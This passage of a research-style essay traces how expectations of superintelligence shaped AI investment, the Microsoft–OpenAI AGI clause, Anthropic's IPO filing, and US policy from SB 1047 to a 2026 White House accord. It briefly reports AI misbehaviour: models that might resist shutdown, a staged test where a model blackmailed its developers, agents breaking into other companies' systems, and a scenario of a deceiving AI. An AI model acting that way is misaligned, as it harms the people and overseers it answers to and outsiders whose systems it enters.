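
The figure of 2.7 is the jump managers would have to believe in if they were acting sensibly, and the Wachters name two ways they might not be. Managers could be caught up in shared optimism, like the companies that laid too much fibre-optic cable in the late 1990s. Or each company could be investing as if it will win the whole market, which they can't all do. To allow for this, the Wachters repeat the calculation for each company as if it would be the only survivor. The required jump ranges from 2.0 for Amazon to 6.1 for Oracle, though Oracle's figure is high partly because it spent so little in 2022. Windfall Trust's *Brief #13* accepts spending as a good measure of companies' beliefs but notes that the result depends on assumptions about market power and the odds of further jumps.

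*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) adds two reasons for caution. The biggest spenders often make the boldest forecasts, so their spending and forecasts support each other, but neither is independent evidence. They also have a great deal of cash and few other investments that look as attractive.

Another way to infer beliefs is to ask whether AI share prices have risen above what future profits can justify. Wang and Chen (2026) examine this separately for chips, cloud services, data centres, model developers and applications in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* They conclude that AI is a real technological revolution with bubbles in some areas. Nvidia had revenue of $81.6 billion in a single quarter of early 2026, so demand for its products is clearly real. Wang and Chen think the risk is greatest among highly valued private model developers, application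 companies with thin profits, and speculative data-centre projects.

They recommend combining several tests, including whether prices are rising at an accelerating rate, how excited investors are, and whether data centres earn back their cost. Their work is mostly a review and a plan for these tests, so the conclusion is more an informed judgement than a measurement. The central test also depends on what the analyst believes about superintelligence. If a share costs $100 and an analyst values the company's future profits at $80 a share, the $20 gap may be a bubble. But an analyst who gave superintelligence a small chance might value the profits at $100 and find no gap.

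### Investment outside the largest companies

Most large companies have not joined the building boom. In *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms*, Yu, Fleming and colleagues (2026) used a language model to score AI use by 510 S&P 500 companies, based on their annual reports from 2016 to 2025. They found no significant link between a company's AI use and its capital spending. Fewer than half a dozen technology companies account for the surge in capital spending, which spans only two years of their data.

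Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market*, did find a link between exposure to AI and capital spending, using share prices instead of annual reports. They used data from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to more than 400 AI models and handles about 2% of worldwide use. They defined a company's exposure as how closely its share price followed the weekly growth of AI use over 26 weeks, after allowing for the stock market as a whole. Companies one standard deviation more exposed than average went on to increase their capital spending about 9% faster.

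This may mean that investors recognised which companies had good uses for AI before those companies spent the money, or that higher share prices made equipment easier to pay for. Either way, the measure tracks AI already in use, so it doesn't show that companies invest because of a distant expectation. Borri and colleagues also measured exposure to AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks and come closer than chatbots to most ideas of AGI. That exposure predicted slower growth in job advertisements, but it didn't predict investment once they controlled for exposure to AI in general.

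### Revenue, orders and cheap finance

Ordinary demand can explain much of the spending on data centres. In *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, Bank of Italy economists Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) estimated that the services sold from new data centres could soon add about as much to US output as building them did. They based this on how heavily customers use existing data centres, what customers pay for chip time, and how quickly the equipment earns back its cost. None of this requires AGI, but demand must last because the equipment needs replacing every few years.

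The Business Times' *Anthropic prices blockbuster IPO at US$83 a share* (2026) reports that Anthropic's annualized revenue was $81 billion at the end of October, up $10 billion in a month. The number of customers bringing in at least $100,000 a year rose from just over 1,500 at the end of 2025 to 11,900 in September. The company made a small operating profit in the second quarter and a small operating loss in the third.

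Anthropic has promised to spend nearly $900 billion on computing, about eleven times its annualized October revenue. Its contracts require it to pay Google $111 billion and Amazon $110 billion "regardless of actual usage", according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Zvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. It has also agreed to pay Musk's SpaceXAI up to $120.5 billion by 2029, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026).

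These contracts make it harder to separate spending driven by ordinary profit from spending driven by the expectation of superintelligence. An Amazon manager who thinks superintelligence is nonsense can sensibly build a data centre for a customer that has signed a ten-year contract. The customer may have signed because it expects AI to do most research before the contract ends. Amazon's spending would then look like ordinary business in its accounts, even though it depended on the customer's expectation. Amazon and Google also own shares in Anthropic, so some of the money they invest returns to them as payment for computing.

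Cheap finance matters too, although some companies can raise money more cheaply than others. By June 2026 Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still held about $132 billion of it in cash and short-term investments. Borrowing is harder for it because its bonds are rated BB+, one notch below investment grade. High share prices could also keep the boom going. Caballero (2026), in *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"*, argues that the savings of wealthy shareholders make finance cheaper, so the economy can end up with a great deal of AI equipment or little, depending on confidence, much like the 100 firms in the earlier example. A loss of confidence could then cause a self-fulfilling crash.

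The cloud companies have signed contracts and paying customers, and because they are rivals, none of them wants to stop spending first. Meta and the laboratories are therefore the best places to look for an effect of expecting a singularity.

### The AGI clause

For almost seven years, money and legal rights in the contracts between Microsoft and OpenAI depended on AGI. Willison traces the AGI wording through the companies' announcements.

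| Date | How AGI would be recognised | What depended on it |
|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | Left to OpenAI | Microsoft could sell only "pre-AGI" technology |
| 2023, reported December 2024 | Systems able to earn about $100 billion in total profit | Microsoft kept its rights until then |
| October 2025 | OpenAI declares it and an independent expert panel confirms it | Microsoft's exclusive rights, access to research, and share of revenue |
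| April 2026 | No longer matters | Nothing |

In 2019 OpenAI needed money for computing but did not want to sell the rights to its main goal, artificial general intelligence (AGI). It agreed to license the technology it developed before AGI, and Microsoft invested $1 billion. Microsoft had to accept that its licence would not cover the most valuable technology its money might help create. OpenAI's board would decide when AGI had arrived, and therefore when the licence stopped applying. OpenAI's Charter defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and the board would use that definition.

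The 2023 agreement protected Microsoft from an early announcement of AGI. The Information reported in December 2024 that OpenAI could use the clause only when it had systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total. This definition of AGI depended on profit more than intelligence, so a very capable system that nobody paid for would not meet it. An advertising system could meet it if it were profitable enough. Alphabet earned about $100 billion in 2024 alone, mostly from advertising, without being considered to have achieved AGI.

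In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to confirm any declaration by OpenAI that it had achieved AGI. Until the panel did so, Microsoft would keep exclusive rights, outside developers who built on OpenAI's models would have to reach them through Microsoft's cloud service, and OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue. Microsoft's right to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel confirmed AGI or until 2030, whichever came first. If the revenue share were $10 billion a year, confirmation at the end of 2027 instead of the end of 2030 would save OpenAI $30 billion. That would give OpenAI a strong reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft an equally strong reason to dispute the declaration.

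On 27 February 2026 Microsoft and OpenAI said that the definition and the process were unchanged. Two months later they replaced both with dates. Microsoft's licence now runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive, and Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of its own revenue. OpenAI will pay Microsoft through 2030, up to a fixed total, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress".

The new terms suggest why the companies dropped the clause. OpenAI gained the freedom to sell through other cloud companies and a limit on what it owes, while Microsoft gained a licence and an income that no panel could end early. Shareholders would also have found the old arrangement difficult to value, and OpenAI confidentially filed for a stock-market listing that June. The companies wrote the clause when AGI seemed distant enough to leave vague. As the systems improved, the vagueness became a financial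 risk, because a ruling either way could have moved tens of billions of dollars.

Under the earlier terms, a public claim by Altman that AGI had arrived could have started a dispute with his largest partner, but no payment depended on his July 2026 announcement that we were in the singularity.

### Existential risk in a share prospectus

Anthropic published its prospectus, the document that US law requires before a company sells shares to the public, on 26 October 2026. Its risk factors include a warning that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Some headlines are less cautious than the filing. Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026), which covers an earlier draft, reports Anthropic as saying that its technology "poses" such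 risks, whereas the public filing presents the danger as a possibility. The filing also says that people have raised the concern "both within our organization" and outside it, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans*. Zvi, who read the whole filing, complains that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and plays the danger down.

The risk section takes up 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's draft IPO filing, or 28%. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, gave about 38 of the 277 pages in its prospectus to risks, or 14%, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. Some of Anthropic's warnings are unusual. The company says its models might resist being shut down, and that a "catastrophic AI-related incident" could cause damage too great to insure, according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO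 Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. It also treats the possible sentience of its models as a commercial risk, since governments might restrict their use.

A risk factor in a prospectus is weak evidence of what a company believes. Shareholders can sue if the prospectus leaves out an important danger, so lawyers have good reason to include everything, and adding a warning costs almost nothing. How a company spends its money is better evidence. Hindustan Times reports that in a sample week in July, about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research went to safety work. That is a substantial expense, but less than most people would expect from a company that thought extinction was likely.

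The filing's business plan shows the effect of the expectation more clearly. Zvi interprets the core of the plan as "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, and reads Anthropic as claiming that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't manage this. CBS News reports that Anthropic also describes self-improvement as a danger in the filing, because a model could pass its flaws on to its successors and new models could arrive too quickly for the company to test them. Anthropic is making Vinge's argument from competition to investors whose money will help pay for the race.

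The warnings did not deter investors, who asked for several times the number of shares on offer. On 18 November Anthropic priced the shares at $83, above the $70 to $78 it had hoped for. Investors may have thought the danger remote, but someone who took it seriously could also have bought shares, because refusing to buy would not have made that person any safer.

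## The policy record: which documents reached governments and what followed

Governments publish bills, orders and hearing transcripts with names and dates, whereas companies can keep their reasons private. These records make it possible to check whether a text about superintelligence reached the people who later made a decision, and sometimes whether it changed their minds.

Political scientists use a method called process tracing to follow a text from its author to an official and then to a decision, asking at each step what else could have produced the same result. Some evidence can only rule an influence out. An official who signed an order in May can't have taken the idea from an essay that came out in June. If the official signed in July, the essay is a possible source, but so is anything else that happened before then. Other evidence comes close to proving influence, such as a draft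 that copies the essay's wording or a memo that cites it. The political scientist Stephen Van Evera called the first kind a "hoop" test and the second a "smoking-gun" test. The lack of a memo doesn't rule out influence, because officials seldom write down what they have been reading.

### A California bill and the complaint about distraction

The link from document to legislation is easiest to trace for SB 1047, a bill on the most expensive AI models that California state senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. One of its official sponsors was the campaigning arm of the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that in 2023 had organised a one-sentence public statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. Sponsorship is on the public record in California, so the link doesn't have to be inferred from similarities between the texts.

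The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10^26 operations to train. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, hire outside auditors and report dangerous incidents. The state's attorney general could have sued a developer over mass casualties or damage of at least $500 million.

Zoe Lofgren, a Democrat who represents part of Silicon Valley in Congress, wrote to Wiener that August that the bill concentrated on extreme and hypothetical scenarios and largely ignored demonstrable harms such as discrimination and deepfakes. Her letter applied the distraction complaint to legislators rather than to the ordinary readers whom Hoes and Gilardi studied. Supporters replied that the bill imposed ordinary duties to test a product before releasing it and to answer for the damage if it causes a disaster. A legislator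 who had never heard of an intelligence explosion could have voted for the bill out of fear of an attack on the power grid. The duty to keep a shutdown switch probably owes most to the extinction debate, although factories also have emergency stops.

The legislature's other work is a fair test of the complaint. In the month before he vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom signed 17 other bills on generative AI, including some against sexual and political deepfakes. The critics' best evidence is a bill against discrimination by automated decision systems, which failed at the end of the same session. But business groups also opposed that bill, and amendments had already narrowed it to employment, so it's hard to attribute its failure to SB 1047.

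Newsom vetoed SB 1047, objecting that it looked only at the largest models and might give the public a false sense of security. OpenAI, Google and Meta had also lobbied against it. A year later he signed SB 53, by the same senator, which requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. It leaves out the earlier bill's liability for disasters, which would have cost the companies most. People who fear extinction helped to produce this law, but only after the companies had got the liability removed.

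### The race

Leopold Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness* online in June 2024, two months after OpenAI fired him over what it called a leak. In 165 pages he argued that AI was on course for AGI by about 2027 and superintelligence soon after, that only a few hundred people saw this coming, and that the United States had to get there before China. He also expected the government to end up running the work. Fortune (2025) reported that policymakers and national-security officials passed the essay around, but named no official who acted on it. It also reported that Donald Trump's daughter Ivanka praised the essay on social media. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who was at OpenAI at the same time as Aschenbrenner, told the magazine he had felt that some general would read it and decide that it "requires action".

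The essay's effect on investors is easier to trace. Aschenbrenner launched a hedge fund at the same time as the essay, and it managed more than $1.5 billion by October 2025 and had gained 47% after fees in the first half of that year. Graham Duncan, a veteran investor, found the essay provocative, put his own money into the fund and became an adviser to it. The fund's first backers, though, had probably decided to invest before the essay was public. Two of them already knew Aschenbrenner. Patrick Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe, reportedly met him at a dinner in 2021, and the investor Nat Friedman got to know him in 2023 through an earlier blog post.

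On 19 November 2024, five months after the essay, the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission published its annual report. Congress created the commission in 2000 to advise it on China, and the AI policy newsletter Hyperdimensional describes it as well respected in Washington. The report's first recommendation was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to be first to build AGI, with long-term contracts and funding for the leading AI companies. The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China* attributes the proposal to Congress in its headline, but only the commission had made it.

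The evidence suggests that the recommendation came from Michael Kuiken, one of the commissioners, although it clearly resembles Aschenbrenner's argument. Kuiken told Axios (2025) that he had put the idea to the others. He had urged them to assume that China might surprise the United States at any time, and not to wait for the intelligence agencies to discover that it was ahead. The published interview doesn't mention Aschenbrenner. Kuiken may well have read him, but people in the industry had compared AI to the Manhattan Project for years, as Altman did in his 2015 email to Musk.

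Kuiken's argument does not depend on evidence that China is racing, and the report contained very little. The journalist Lovely, in *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, found only a handful of mentions of AGI in the report's 793 pages, all in the passages recommending the race. Yet Jacob Helberg, a commissioner who also advised the chief executive of the defence-software company Palantir, told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI. Lovely also found elementary mistakes in the report, such as calling OpenAI a "closed model", and a definition of AGI that seems to require a system both to equal people and to surpass the best of them at everything.

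Lovely looked for evidence of China's intentions in its published plans. A 2017 government plan set a target of one trillion yuan for the country's AI industry by 2030, which he puts at about $190 billion in today's money. A commercial forecast already expected the Chinese market to reach $155 billion by then. The target looks like an ambition for a large industry, such as a country might have for cars. Lovely doesn't rule out that China is trying to build AGI. The founder of the Chinese company DeepSeek has said that his company is, but one company's plans are weak evidence of the state's.

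Kuiken's assumption is also hard to refute, because a rival preparing a surprise would be quiet too. Lovely's comparison is the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians warned that the Soviet Union had more nuclear missiles than the United States. The warning helped John F. Kennedy win the presidency and justified a large weapons build-up, but it was false. New intelligence later showed that the Soviets had four intercontinental missiles while the United States had dozens.

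By 2025 advocates were citing these texts together. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), which warns that Chinese spies and suppliers could compromise such a project, lists the commission's report, Ivanka Trump's post and Aschenbrenner's essay one after another in its notes. This is good evidence that advocates saw them as one argument, though not that one caused another. The commission's report also reached a local government. Prince William County, Virginia, an area with many data centres, has a copy on its website, but that doesn't show whether anyone there acted on it.

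In June 2025 a hearing of the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party turned into a discussion of superintelligence. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* collects the lawmakers' remarks. Two members were responding to a witness, Mark Beall. Jill Tokuda, a Democrat, called artificial superintelligence one of the largest existential threats people face, and Dusty Johnson, a Republican, suspected that the testimony had "scared the hell out of" many members. Neal Dunn brought up an experiment in which one of Anthropic's models blackmailed its developers in a staged scenario. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, said he was working on an AGI Safety Act. These remarks are much stronger evidence that testimony and laboratory tests reached the members than that any essay did.

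Congress was considering a ten-year ban on state AI laws that same week, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. The hearing may not explain the vote, because opposition had already been growing for weeks among Republican governors and senators. Many of them objected to Washington overriding their states, and would have done so whatever the laws were about.

Two more relevant decisions came after the hearing. The defence law that Congress passed in December 2025 required the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on the future of advanced AI, including AGI. A month earlier, Trump had started the Genesis Mission, which opens the national laboratories' data and supercomputers to AI projects, and his order compared its urgency to that of the Manhattan Project. The comparison remained, but the goal was now faster science rather than a race to acquire AGI. Something similar happened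 with nanotechnology, when officials kept the exciting word but funded nearer-term work.

Dubach (2026), in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, checked the claims in Aschenbrenner's essay two years after it appeared. By May 2026 most of its predictions about technology and infrastructure had come true or were on course, but most of its political prescriptions had not been carried out. The laboratories had not merged, Congress had not voted trillions of dollars, and the government had not used its emergency powers over industry for such a project. Dubach calls this verdict provisional because some of the deadlines run to the end of the decade.

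The United States had loosened its export controls on chips, which is the fact hardest to reconcile with the view that the race to AGI drives American policy. A government that believed the first country to reach AGI would dominate the rest should have tightened them. Officials who defend the sales argue that they keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology, which is how one would reason about an ordinary export market. Nvidia's lobbying may also explain the decision. Either way, rivalry with China was part of American policy before 2024, and it explains most of the policy record without any belief in superintelligence.

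Critics of Aschenbrenner worry that talk of a race could gradually bring one about. One former strategist in the effective altruism movement told Fortune that such talk "becomes a self-fulfilling prophecy". Aaronson fears that people who want to accelerate at any cost will use the essay whatever Aschenbrenner intended. To confirm that the talk is self-fulfilling, we would need Chinese documents that cite the American texts as a reason to speed up, and then American documents that cite the Chinese response.

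### The scenario

*AI 2027* reached a more senior reader, by his own account. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four others wrote it for the AI Futures Project, a non-profit, and published it in April 2025. It is a month-by-month story in which a fictional American company automates its own research, China steals one of its models, and the company finds signs that its newest system is deceiving it. The story has two endings. In one, the race with China continues and AI kills almost everyone by 2030. In the other, the company slows down and regains control of its systems, which leaves a small committee with enormous power.

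Vice President JD Vance told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat in May 2025 that he had read *AI 2027*. Asked whether the United States could pause if the technology became dangerous, he said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. Few documents in this history have such direct evidence of reaching a government, but the record does not show that the scenario changed policy. In February 2025, two months before it came out, Vance had told a summit in Paris that the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that in September 2026 he was still promoting the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. An earlier executive order had already ruled out compulsory licences for new models.

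Reading the scenario may have changed Vance's private view without changing policy, or it may have strengthened the view he already had. The scenario is a warning against racing, but China is close behind throughout the story, and a reader who fears Beijing more than AI can take that as a reason to go faster. Vance's answer to Douthat is consistent with this second possibility, but so would be the answer of any politician who was worried about China and had never read the scenario.

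*AI 2027* gave 2027 as the single most likely year when it was published, though several of its writers already had later median estimates. In November 2025 Kokotajlo said that progress had been somewhat slower than in the scenario and that he now talked about 2030 or so, with a lot of uncertainty. Sriram Krishnan, an AI adviser at the White House, complained that a document called *AI 2027* needed a new name, or at least a correction more prominent than a footnote, because its writers expected 2030 six months later.

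Krishnan was right that the title sounded far more certain than the estimates behind it, but a three-year delay is a weak reason to ignore the argument. Suppose a government needs four years to set up an inspection agency, and being unready when superintelligence arrives would cause a loss of 100. If the chance of arrival within four years is 50%, the expected loss is 50. If forecasters lower the chance to 30%, the expected loss is 30. An agency that costs 10 and halves the loss would save 25 in the first case and 15 in the second, so the government should still build it. Politicians don't usually reason this way. They remember the number in the title, and opponents have an easy reply if the predicted date passes.

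This favours forecasters like Kurzweil, who leave their dates alone, over those like Kokotajlo, who move them and explain why. The scenario's warning can't have delayed the outcome, because nobody slowed AI down in 2025. Prominent forecasters also moved their dates earlier again in 2026, and that October METR estimated that the pace at Anthropic had doubled, which was close to the mechanism in the scenario, though not to its dates.

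In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published a proposal rather than another prediction. Axios' *First look* reports that its six authors, including Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen, want to delay superintelligence until 2040. They call for an international deal among the major powers, including a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China, and for AI companies to open everything except their model weights to outside checks. Companies in several countries would then approach superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of a single year. The year 2040 is a target, like the dates on the chip makers' roadmaps, so it can't turn out wrong in the way 2027 could. Those roadmaps worked partly because every firm gained from keeping to them. Each party to a slowdown gains by cheating if the others comply, which is why the proposal puts so much weight on verification.

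It is hard to tell whether the revision reduced the group's influence, because it is difficult to find a decision that the first version affected. *AI 2027* had the vice president's attention but no visible effect on his policy, and after the revision the group could still get its next proposal into the press. Kokotajlo told Axios it was good to recommend the right thing "even if you think that your audience is probably not going to listen".

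### Rogue agents and the accord

The strongest federal response, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, was a reaction to events. Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia signed it on 29 September 2026. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon were at the White House that day but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

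The accord is one page long and voluntary. Business Standard's *US AI accord* sets out its four layers:

- Controls inside the company, which monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, especially in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry.
- An internal team that checks whether those controls work and gets problems fixed.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator who checks them again.
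- A committee of independent board members who receive both sets of findings.

The accord names no common auditor or testing method, so two companies could both comply and have few results that can be compared. Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as telling companies to press ahead, project optimism and police themselves.

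One of the controls requires companies to make sure that their models don't hack or gain access to technical systems in unintended ways. OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that summer that their agents had broken into other companies' systems, and *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) connects the control's wording to such incidents. This is about the strongest evidence in the record of what prompted a control. A reader of Good or Aschenbrenner would have been more likely to ask for limits on machines that improve themselves, which the four layers don't specifically address.

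The companies' preference for policing themselves is enough to explain why the White House chose a voluntary accord. The incidents don't explain it, because President Biden had obtained voluntary commitments on outside testing from seven AI companies in July 2023, before any agent had broken into anything. The accord's structure resembles the way listed companies in the United States already oversee their accounts, with internal controls, internal auditors, an outside auditor and an audit committee of the board. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, used to chair the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces the rules for this oversight. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports his appointment to lead a "Super Intelligence Force" on 4 October, five days after the signing. He may have advised on the text earlier, but the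 appointment isn't evidence that he did.

The expectation of superintelligence probably mattered in a less direct way. The accord asks companies to monitor the "alignment" of their models, a word that spread from the small group of people who worried about superintelligence before there were any models to align. The American political scientist John Kingdon argued in 1984 that policy proposals often wait years for a problem that people can attach them to. Outside evaluators, tests for dangerous abilities and safety teams inside laboratories were all already available in 2026, and much of the early work on them came from people who expected superintelligence. Without that work, officials would still have responded to the break-ins, perhaps with ordinary computer-security rules.

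The companies have since accepted dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that at a meeting on 3 December they agreed to form their internal teams, hire outside auditors and announce a process for the controls by 31 December 2026. They are to have minimum standards for those controls in place by 31 January 2027, and aim for their board committees to meet by then. No law punishes a company that misses a date, though the embarrassment of failing publicly in front of five rivals might be enough to make companies comply.

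### The name

On the day of the accord, Trump also signed Executive Order 14434, which requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence" and "AI". This is the most visible official use of the Singularity's vocabulary, but the expectation of a Singularity seems to have had little influence on the order.

IBTimes UK's *'The Path To Losing All 50 States'* recounts that on 19 September Trump asked his followers on Truth Social, his social network, to choose a new name for AI from Superior Intelligence, Extreme Intelligence and Supreme Intelligence. Three days later he told the United Nations General Assembly that the name should be super intelligence, which had not been on the list. MeriTalk reports that he objected to "artificial" because it makes the technology sound fake. He probably did not take the term from Bostrom, since his first list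 left it out and included "Extreme". He may still have picked it up from the executives around him, some of whom had used it in the names of their companies and laboratories, and he told reporters that the greatest people in the field had made the change.

The obvious rival explanation for the order is that AI had become unpopular. The Hindustan Times, which prints the order in full, presents it as a response to a branding problem and cites a poll in which 71% of people wanted stricter guardrails and 73% would oppose a new data centre in their community. Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) also cites a run of incidents with rogue agents, and argues that a new name addresses neither problem. The name is an odd choice for calming people, because it already referred to a machine that might escape human control. Trump said on 4 December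 that the technology "might be too super" at times and that people had to be careful with it.

Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that about 45 local measures on data centres were on ballots in November 2026, and that about 33 restrictive ones passed. People were voting mainly about electricity bills, noise and strain on infrastructure. A politician who cites those votes as a mandate against superintelligence is reading too much into them, and so is one who expects talk of superintelligence to change how people vote.

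The order makes "Super Intelligence" a new legal name for artificial intelligence, which a 2020 statute defines as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions towards objectives that people set. The term therefore covers even spam filters. Members of Congress are using "superintelligence" in something like its older sense. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced bills on 23 and 24 September to ban superintelligence and to pause advanced AI until a new federal department is ready to regulate it.

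| Who uses the word | What it covers | A spam filter? | The best models of late 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14434 | Everything the 2020 statute calls AI | Yes | Yes |
| Sponsors' summary of the ban | AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks, or could disempower humanity | No | Arguably |
| House bill, as reported in the press | AI that surpasses people across most fields, or could destroy or disempower humanity | No | Probably not |
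| Older technical sense | AI far better than the best humans in nearly every field | No | No |

Whether the ban covers systems that match human performance or only those that surpass it could decide whether a company is breaking the law. Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* sets the bar at matching human performance, which an advocate could argue today's models already do on a broad range of tasks. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* describes the House bill as requiring a system to surpass people. Individuals who break the ban could face 20 years in prison, which the sponsors compare to the penalties for illegally developing nuclear weapons. The pause would apply to models trained with at least 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in SB 1047 and in Biden's 2023 order.

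The proposed ban on building superintelligence depends more heavily on the expectation of superintelligence than any other American document in this history. Someone who thinks superintelligence is a fantasy could still see the sense in a bill about testing or liability, but would see nothing for the ban to prohibit. Both bills were still in committee in early December. The documents with more practical force, such as SB 53 and the accord, contain measures that a sceptic could also support.

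The order has little legal force. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026), a law firm's note for clients, points out that it changes no statute, places no duty on private parties and carries no penalty. Trump has gone further in his posts, declaring on 8 October that anyone who still wrote "artificial intelligence" was "THE ENEMY". On 28 November, annoyed with a Fox News presenter, he said that the SEC would soon make the new term compulsory, though the commission had announced no such plan. The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026) explains that a binding rule would probably need a formal process with a cost analysis, and that companies could challenge it as compelled speech.

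A law that defined every chatbot and sorting program as Super Intelligence would do more damage than the order has. A company would need a new word to warn in its prospectus that a machine far more intelligent than people might escape its control. Meta shows how easily the term could cause confusion. Zuckerberg signed the Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers models the company already sells, while Alexandr Wang, his chief AI officer, was warning that people may not be able to control superintelligence in the older sense.

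Agencies have mostly complied, but unevenly. The Food and Drug Administration adopted the term on 16 November and assured the companies it regulates that nothing else had changed. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) describes a State Department page that calls a supply chain initiative the department's flagship effort on Super Intelligence but uses "AI" four times further down. The Energy Department announced awards to advance Super Intelligence for science, but half of the 12 listed projects had "AI" in their names. Newsom ordered California's agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence" whatever the federal government called it.

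The order also gave the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days, until 28 November, to send Trump a proposed legal definition of Super Intelligence that reflected the abilities the order celebrates. No proposal had become public by 6 December, but the order doesn't require publication, so Kratsios may have met the deadline. Only Congress can change the statute, however, and Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027. Ted Lieu, a Democratic representative from California, has guaranteed that Congress will not call AI by the new name, except for a frontier language model that has reached or nearly reached superintelligence.
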